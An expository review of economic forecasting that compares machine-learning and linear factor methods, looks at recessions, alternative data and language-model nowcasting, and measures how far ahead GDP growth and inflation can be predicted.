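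Neural networks are even more flexible, so they need many more coefficients. As a check on their main results, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues fed about 130 inputs into a network with one layer of 32 units. The network had more than 4,000 coefficients to fit with fewer than 700 months of data. To limit overfitting, they stopped the fitting early and averaged five networks. Tang (2020), in *Application of Nonlinear Autoregressive with Exogenous Input (NARX) neural network*, says that networks find the most relevant inputs automatically, but also lists a low tolerance for irrelevant and redundant inputs among their weaknesses.

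In a crisis, an ordinary random forest can't predict a value lower than the lowest in its data, because its forecast is an average of past outcomes. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) tested this with 112 monthly British series in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* A forest that fits a small linear regression within each group can predict values outside the past range, and some versions of it substantially improved forecasts of hours worked during the pandemic. For some variables, the best machine-learning methods had errors 40 to 50 percent lower than the benchmark's. No method was best for every variable, and the inability to predict unprecedented values is sometimes an advantage because it rules out absurd forecasts.

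### Changing the data and the model separately

Many studies compare a new method that uses many series with an old one that uses few, so it is unclear whether the method or the extra series made the difference. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by applying both linear and nonlinear methods, first to a variable's own past and then to factors from a large database. They forecast five monthly American variables from 1980 to 2017, re-estimating the models as they moved forward, and repeated the exercise for quarterly GDP with 248 series. They used revised data, so their estimates of the gains from extra series may be somewhat too large.

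The table shows results for average GDP growth and consumer price inflation over different horizons. The figures are again RMSEs relative to a linear model that uses only the variable's own past.

| Forecast | Own past, kernel | Own past, forest | Many series, linear | Many series, kernel | Many series, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, next quarter | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| GDP, next 4 quarters | 1.01 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
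| GDP, next 8 quarters | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Consumer prices, next month | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Consumer prices, next 12 months | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Consumer prices, next 24 months | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

For GDP forecasts up to a year ahead, adding information mattered more than changing the model class. Adding series to a linear model reduced the RMSE by 12 to 18 percent, whereas applying a nonlinear formula to past GDP growth alone made forecasts slightly or clearly worse. The large database improved the random forest's forecasts more than the linear model's only at the two-year horizon.

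For inflation over the next twelve months, the most accurate method in the table was the kernel method using past inflation alone, which reduced the RMSE by 17 percent. Adding the factors removed nearly all of that gain, but it made the random forest more accurate. Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues compared many methods for forecasting American inflation with a large database and found that the random forest did best. So whether extra series help to forecast inflation depends a good deal on the method.

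These few results come from a comparison of more than 40 models, so some of the best figures will be partly due to luck. The pattern for GDP is more convincing because the linear factor model is a standard method that nobody had to select after seeing the results.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues nevertheless call nonlinearity "the true game changer". They base that conclusion on forecasts of five monthly variables: industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and an interest-rate spread. In their quarterly exercise, they found a statistically significant benefit from nonlinearity for investment, incomes and PCE inflation, but not for GDP or consumption.

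Chi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They forecast American unemployment one month ahead with deep neural networks and about 130 series, and found that shrinkage was essential but nonlinearity added little. The difference in horizon probably explains most of the disagreement. Unemployment rarely moves far enough in a single month for nonlinearity to matter much. In the 2020 study, the linear factor model and the forest with factors had almost equal ratios for unemployment one month ahead, at 0.94 and 0.93, but at 24 months the ratios were 0.88 and 0.79.

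Chi and colleagues also forecast the whole range of possible outcomes. The risk of an unusually bad month varied a lot over time, while the chance of an unusually good one hardly changed. A large database may therefore help warn of unusually bad months even when it barely improves the central forecast.

### Recessions and calm periods

An average over 38 years can hide large differences between recessions and other times, so the next table compares forecasts for the following twelve months in each. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report the figures for recessions. The figures for other months are approximate, based on their overall results and the share of test months that fell in a recession, about one in eight.

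| Variable | Method | Recession months | Other months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | Many series, linear | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Industrial production | Own past, kernel | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Industrial production | Many series, forest | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Consumer prices | Many series, linear | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Consumer prices | Own past, kernel | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Consumer prices | Many series, forest | 0.93 | 0.84 |

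For industrial production, the linear factor model was 17 percent better than the benchmark in recessions and about 17 percent worse the rest of the time. These effects cancelled out over the whole period, giving a ratio of 1.00. That average doesn't show that the 134 extra series improved the forecast in recessions, when it mattered most, and made it worse in other months.

GDP forecasts show a milder version of the same pattern. Four quarters ahead, the factor model reduced the RMSE by 30 percent in recessions and, by the same calculation, by at most a few percent at other times. For inflation, however, the two nonlinear methods improved forecasts more outside recessions than during them.

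Judging models only on recession months, however, favors pessimistic ones. A model that predicted falling output every month would do very well in those months and very badly in the rest. To benefit from the larger model's better results in recessions, a forecaster would have to know when to switch to it.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues looked for conditions that forecasters can observe at the time of the forecast and under which nonlinear methods do especially well. The advantage of these methods was much larger when economic uncertainty was high, and also larger when credit was tight or house prices were falling. The level of the PMI made no clear difference. Forecasters could use these results as a rough guide to how much weight to give a nonlinear model, though the evidence comes from only a few episodes.

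Gains can be larger in a small economy that depends heavily on trade. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used about 70 variables to estimate Singapore's GDP growth for the 26 quarters from early 2017 to mid-2023. Linear models with shrinkage, methods that condense the data into components, and neural networks typically had errors 40 to 60 percent lower than the benchmarks. Combining the best models reduced the errors further. Nonlinearity can't have been the main reason for these gains, because linear methods achieved them too. But 26 quarters are a small sample, and much of the variation in growth over that period came from the pandemic.

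### Finer detail

Forecasters can also split an indicator into its parts. Suppose inflation is 3 percentage points above normal, and that shocks to energy prices disappear within a month while 90 percent of a shock to services prices remains. The best forecast for next month is normal inflation if energy caused the whole rise, and 2.7 points above normal if services did. A forecaster who sees only total inflation has to predict something in between.

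The extra detail can make a forecast worse, because the forecaster has to estimate how persistent each part is, and errors in the separate forecasts may all go in the same direction. Kirstin Hubrich forecast the components of euro area consumer prices separately and added up the results. For inflation a year ahead, this did not necessarily improve on forecasting the total directly. When the parts move together, splitting them mainly adds coefficients to estimate. Detail should help most when the parts behave very differently and one of them has just moved sharply, as energy did in 2021 and 2022.

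### New kinds of data

Adding text or payment records to 130 official series may give a forecaster information that those series lack, often weeks earlier. Eleni Kalamara and colleagues counted economic terms in three British newspapers and used machine learning to forecast from the counts. The text improved forecasts of GDP, inflation and unemployment, especially in periods of stress. Newspapers may report a bank failure or a closed border the next day, while its effects take weeks to appear in the official figures.

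James Chapman and Ajit Desai used Canadian payments records to estimate current economic conditions. These records cover card purchases and transfers between companies and are available almost immediately. Combining them with machine-learning methods reduced estimation errors by up to 40 percent, with the largest gains during the pandemic. Because this reduction reflects both new data and new methods, it does not measure the contribution of the payments data alone.

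New data also tend to have a short history. A payments series that starts in the 2000s covers the financial crisis and the pandemic but no other recession of comparable size, so forecasters largely have to guess how much weight to give it in the next one. Measures of supply-chain pressure had the same problem in 2021. A short history matters less for estimating the current quarter, because consumer spending is itself part of GDP.

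### Language models and outcomes they have already seen

A language model with web access can use almost any published information, from statistical releases to news reports, but it is hard to test on past periods. Suppose a researcher gives a model data up to December 2021 and asks it to forecast inflation for 2022. If the model's training text includes articles from 2023, that text probably states the 2022 inflation rate many times, so an accurate answer could come from memory alone.

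Telling the model to ignore everything after 2021 doesn't reliably keep later information out of its forecasts. It may avoid repeating the inflation figure but still be influenced by what it has learned about the war in Ukraine or the rise in interest rates. The problem resembles testing an old forecasting method on revised data, but it is worse because the model may have already learned the outcome.

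Time-series foundation models can have the same problem. These large networks are trained on huge collections of series from many fields, and a forecaster can apply them to a new series without refitting them. Their training data can include the public economic data that researchers use to test them. Andrea Carriero, Davide Pettenuzzo and Shubhranshu Shekhar compared several such models with standard econometric methods on FRED-MD. The best were competitive, but they did not generally beat established models that use many series.

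*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* uses only forecasts collected before the official figure was published, so the models could not look it up. Four language models with web search estimated 16 American indicators every hour, starting in the last week of the month or quarter concerned and stopping at the release. The main test covered periods from November 2025 to March 2026. When the researchers let a model continue after a release, its estimates jumped to the published value, so a test run after the release could easily have given misleading results.

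The researchers compared the models with the median forecast of professional economists. A model scores 0 if it matches the professionals and 1 if it perfectly predicts how share prices react to the release. The score gives more weight to indicators that usually have a larger effect on share prices. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.004, effectively tying with the professionals, and the other three scored somewhat lower.

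The language models did better than the professionals on production and housing, and worse on spending and prices. Consumer prices, retail sales and the PCE price index accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall. This may be because data related to housing and production, such as weekly mortgage applications, come out more often, so a model that searches every hour can find something new. The professionals' inflation forecasts are already very good.

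Web search seemed to bring in relevant news about prices. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of March consumer price inflation rose from about 2.7 percent to about 3 percent, close to the figure published two days later. Also on 8 April, an official report showed an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve released minutes that mentioned upside risks to inflation. This news may have caused the rise in the estimate, but the timing alone does not prove it.

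The main test covers only a few months, and its models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. It also can't separate the effect of information from the effect of method, because the language models and the professionals differ in both. A smaller test in July and August 2026 comes closer to separating them by using one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three set-ups.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
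| Single agent with web search | −0.080 |
| Same agent with a financial-analysis tool | −0.055 |
| Team of agents, one of which checks the estimate | 0.020 |

The improvement from the financial tool was too small to distinguish from chance. The team had the best score, mainly because it departed less from the professionals' forecast and was more often right about the direction when it did (54 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the single agent). The single agent predicted surprises about one and a half times as large, on average, as those that occurred. The single agent's main weakness was overreacting to what it found, and a wider search would not have fixed that.

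## How far ahead output and inflation can be predicted

Although more data and better methods improve some forecasts, part of growth and inflation would stay unpredictable even with complete information. Economists can't observe that part directly, but they can measure how much better actual forecasts are than predicting the long-run average, and how far ahead that advantage lasts.

### A measure of predictability

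The usual measure compares two average squared errors:

predictability = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of the long-run average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the average scores 0.

Suppose that half of any deviation of growth from its average carries over to the next quarter, and that each quarter also brings a new shock with a variance of 1. If growth is 2 points above average today, the best forecast is 1 point above average for the next quarter and half a point for the one after. The forecast error comes from the shocks that arrive after the forecast is made. Its variance is 1 one quarter ahead and 1 + 0.25 two quarters ahead, because half of the first shock remains and half squared is a quarter. As the horizon lengthens, the variance approaches 1.333, which is also the mean squared error from always predicting average growth.

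| Quarters ahead | Error variance | Predictability if half remains (%) | Predictability if 90 percent remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 25 | 81 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 6 | 66 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 1.6 | 53 |
| 4 | 1.328 | 0.4 | 43 |

Even one quarter ahead, explaining 25 percent of the variance lowers the RMSE by only 13 percent. At four quarters, the gain is so small that errors in estimating the average and the rate of decay would probably erase it.

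Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, give a more general form:

P = 1 − E[L(e_j)] / E[L(e_k)]

Here e_j is the error of a forecast j periods ahead, e_k is the error of one made much further ahead, and L is the user's loss from an error. L can be the squared error, or it can penalise forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. The benchmark is a long-range forecast instead of an average, so the measure also works for series with no fixed average.

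The result depends heavily on whether the variable is expressed as a level or a growth rate. Diebold and Kilian applied the measure to the level of US private investment around its trend, using ten-year-ahead forecasts as the benchmark. Predictability was close to 80 percent at one quarter, about 20 percent at one year and essentially zero beyond two years. These figures are high compared with those for GDP growth below, mainly because this quarter's level is a good guide to next quarter's even when the change between them is hard to predict.

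### Where growth forecasts stop helping

Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, looked for the horizon beyond which forecasts are no better than predicting the average. Using American and Canadian data for 1969–2004, they tested models based on a variable's own past, factor models with more than 200 quarterly series, and averages of the two. The predictability of quarterly GDP growth fell below 5 percent after one quarter in both countries, even with the best method.

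Economists often forecast much further ahead than that. Galbraith and Tkacz surveyed about eighty published studies of various economic variables. The typical study of American GDP went up to eight quarters ahead, and one went up to forty. Weather forecasters, by comparison, rarely issue daily temperature forecasts more than seven days ahead.

Professional forecasters can use any indicator, as well as their own judgement, but they don't seem to do much better. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) tested the average forecast from the Consensus Economics survey for seven large economies and the euro area, mostly for 1996–2016. One test compares the squared forecast errors with the variance of the outcomes. The other regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and counts a horizon as informative if the slope is reliably positive. A forecast that is always a percentage point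 too high could fail the first test and pass the second.

The table shows the last informative horizon in quarters, counting the current quarter as zero. Growth is measured from one quarter to the next, and inflation over a year.

| Economy | Growth, error test | Growth, slope test | Inflation, error test | Inflation, slope test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Euro area | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
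| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Italy | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| France | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

These limits are probably somewhat too short, because the tests easily miss weak predictability. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a series of the same type as the worked example, which always remains slightly predictable. With 50 or 100 forecasts, the tests most often put the limit at one quarter, and they detected predictability as far as four quarters ahead in only 1 to 3 percent of the simulations. The error test also uses the average over the period being forecast, which no forecaster knew in advance. The 2021 version of the study adds tests against an average calculated only from data available at the time.

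### Why the inflation estimates disagree

Inflation can be predicted three quarters ahead and growth two, mostly because of how yearly inflation is calculated. Inflation over a year adds up four quarterly price changes. When forecasters predict it three quarters ahead, the first of those quarters is the current one, and they already know much of what happened to prices in it. Suppose that quarterly price changes are pure chance, each with a variance of 1, and that forecasters know the first one. The yearly rate then has a variance of 4, but the forecast error has a variance of only 3, so predictability is 25 percent without any foresight. Four quarters ahead, it drops to zero. Breitung and Knüppel therefore interpret their results as a sign of substantial difficulty in forecasting inflation.

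Galbraith and Tkacz found instead that inflation in both countries was still predictable 36 months ahead, the longest horizon they tried. But they warn that a change in average inflation during the period may have exaggerated its predictability. Suppose inflation averages 8 percent for ten years and 2 percent for the next ten, with unpredictable noise of variance 1 around each level. Always predicting the 20-year average of 5 percent gives a mean squared error of 9 + 1 = 10. A forecaster who only knows the current level has a mean squared error of about 1, except around the change. Measured predictability is therefore close to 90 percent, although the forecaster can't predict the movements within either decade or the change between them.

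The two studies are therefore compatible. Forecasters could tell periods of high inflation from periods of low inflation, which was useful when average inflation was changing a lot. When inflation was stable, they could foresee little beyond the price changes that had already happened.

The results in the table exclude Japan's sales tax increases of 1997 and 2014. When Breitung and Knüppel included them, the Japanese inflation forecasts were informative at least six quarters ahead on both tests. The government had announced the increases well in advance, so forecasters knew roughly when prices would jump. The limit thus depends on what forecasters know, and one piece of reliable news about the future can extend it considerably.

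### The record of central banks and other forecasters

Central banks publish forecasts well beyond these limits. Since 2016, Eurosystem staff have projected the euro area economy up to three years ahead, as Breitung and Knüppel note in *The trouble with predictions* (2018). The Federal Reserve's *What is the Summary of Economic Projections?* says that American policymakers publish projections four times a year for the current year, the next two years and the longer run.

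The table gives approximate RMSEs for the policymakers' median December projections, calculated from the published medians and revised outcomes for 2017 to 2025. Growth and PCE inflation are measured from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. The benchmark is a constant forecast of 2 percent, which is the Federal Reserve's inflation target and roughly the policymakers' estimate of long-run growth.

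| Forecast | RMSE, GDP growth (points) | RMSE, inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| For the next year | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| For the year after next | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Always 2 percent | 1.8 | 1.9 |

For growth, the policymakers did no better than the constant even one year ahead. The pandemic is only part of the reason. In December 2022 they expected growth of 0.5 percent in 2023, but the economy grew by more than 3 percent. For inflation, they did slightly better than the constant one year ahead and no better two years ahead. Nearly all of the inflation error comes from 2021 and 2022. Without those two years, their RMSE one year ahead is about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the constant, so they foresaw small movements in inflation but almost none of the large one. This comparison uses only seven forecasts.

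Ormerod and Mounfield cite an average absolute error of 1.43 percent of GDP for one-year-ahead forecasts in 13 European countries from 1971 to 1995. That is about half the 2.91 percent by which GDP changed in an average year, but this comparison amounts to testing the forecasts against a prediction of zero growth, which is much easier to beat than a prediction of average growth.

### Recessions a year ahead

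Forecast errors have also tended to follow the business cycle. Ormerod and Mounfield report that American forecasters generally overestimated growth in slowdowns and recessions and underestimated it in recoveries and booms.

Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted 153 years in which a country's GDP fell. The average private forecast made in April of the preceding year predicted only five of those falls. Forecasters usually lowered their numbers as the recession approached, but they underestimated its depth until the year was almost over. Official forecasts were nearly identical to private ones, so neither group seems to have had useful information that the other lacked.

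Five out of 153 is a terrible record, but part of the reason is that a central forecast averages the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose growth is 2.5 percent in a normal year and −1.5 percent in a recession. A forecaster who puts the chance of a recession at 40 percent should predict 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9 percent. The forecast turns negative only if the chance exceeds 62.5 percent, so a forecaster can correctly see a high risk of recession and still be counted as missing it.

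Judging forecasters by the probabilities they give is fairer, but they haven't done well on those either. American forecasters thought a fall in GDP was unlikely just before the 2001 recession, and in late 2022 they thought a recession was likely, but none followed.

### Does growth look like noise?

Ormerod and Mounfield argue that forecasters can't do much better, whatever theory or technique they use, because past growth contains so little information about future growth. They tested this with annual figures for GDP per head in 17 countries, mostly from 1871 to 1994.

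1. For each country, they built a table with one row per year and 13 columns: growth in that year, growth in the year before, and so on back to 12 years before. This covers the usual length of a business cycle.
2. They calculated the correlations between the columns.
3. They calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting 13 × 13 matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one particular pattern across the columns, and together they add up to 13.
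4. They compared the eigenvalues with those of tables filled with random numbers.

If growth followed a regular cycle, one or two patterns would account for most of the variation, and the matrix would have one or two large eigenvalues and many near zero. With random numbers and endless data, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a table of limited size, chance correlations spread them out. Random matrix theory gives the approximate limits for N columns and T rows:

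limits = (1 ± √(N/T))²

With 13 columns and 112 rows, the limits are 0.435 and 1.797. These limits are exact only for very large tables, so Ormerod and Mounfield also simulated 5,000 random tables of the same size, whose eigenvalues ranged from 0.329 to 2.005. For contrast, they ran the test on yearly sunspot numbers, which scientists can predict well.

| Series | Largest eigenvalue | Second largest |
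|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 5.39 | 4.13 |
| UK growth | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| US growth | 2.17 | 2.05 |
| Canadian growth | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| Danish growth | 1.83 | within the theoretical limits |
| Growth in 11 other countries | within the theoretical limits | within the theoretical limits |

Two patterns account for 73 percent of the variation in sunspots but only about a third of the variation in American growth. A series in which half of each year's deviation from the mean carried over to the next year would have a largest eigenvalue of about 2.8. Annual growth in these countries is evidently less persistent than such a series.

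Ormerod and Mounfield accept that growth data contain a little genuine information, and somewhat more in the post-war United States. For all 17 countries together, the difference between the actual and random eigenvalues has a p-value of 0.073, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Quarterly American data since 1947 differ more from noise, with two eigenvalues above 3.1, compared with a maximum of 2.54 in the simulations.

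A more basic limit is that the test uses only the history of growth. In the earlier example, next quarter's growth is 2 + 0.5x + z + noise. If x and z are independent from one quarter to the next, past growth contains no information about future growth, and the eigenvalues would look like those of noise. But a forecaster who followed x and z would cut the error variance from 3 to 1, a predictability of 67 percent. The test also relies on correlations, so it can miss nonlinear relationships.

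The test therefore supports a narrower claim than Ormerod and Mounfield's, namely that extrapolating past growth is of little help in forecasting. It doesn't settle whether other indicators help. Tests by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues showed that they do help somewhat for GDP up to a year ahead, but the gain may not extend much further. Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith (2003), in *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, found that factor models made forecasts of output growth more accurate at short horizons. According to Galbraith and Tkacz's summary of that study, the extra series did not appreciably extend the horizon at which forecasts were useful.

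### Why the true figure is higher, and why it moves

In the same example, measured predictability is zero for a forecaster with neither indicator, 33 percent for one who follows x, and 67 percent for one who follows both, although the economy is the same in all three cases. Additional relevant information can only lower the error variance of the best forecast, so predictability measured from actual forecasts is a lower bound on predictability with complete information. Breitung and Knüppel make the same point about their horizons, noting that forecasters might find information with a richer method where they find none with an existing one.

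The bound applies to the true averages, so an estimate from a few decades of data can be too high. The estimate can be raised by a shift in the variable's average, as with inflation before 2004, by the use of revised data, or by choosing the best of many methods after seeing their results. A low estimate, however, does not prove that a variable is unpredictable.

Predictability, the share of variance that can be predicted, also changes over time. American growth became much steadier after the mid-1980s. Inflation did too, which made simple forecasting rules hard to beat. In Koenig's equations for GDP and the PMI, quarterly growth had a variance of about 17 over 1948–2002, of which the PMI explained 8 and left 9 unexplained. For 1983–2002, the variance was about 5.4, with 1.8 explained and 3.6 unexplained. The PMI's share fell from nearly half to a third because the predictable part of growth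 shrank more than the unpredictable part.

After 1983, a forecaster using the same indicator with the same skill would have seemed to improve if judged by RMSE but to get worse if judged by predictability. When large swings return, errors can grow, but an indicator that barely beat the average in calm years may become useful again, as unemployment was for forecasting inflation in the early 1980s.
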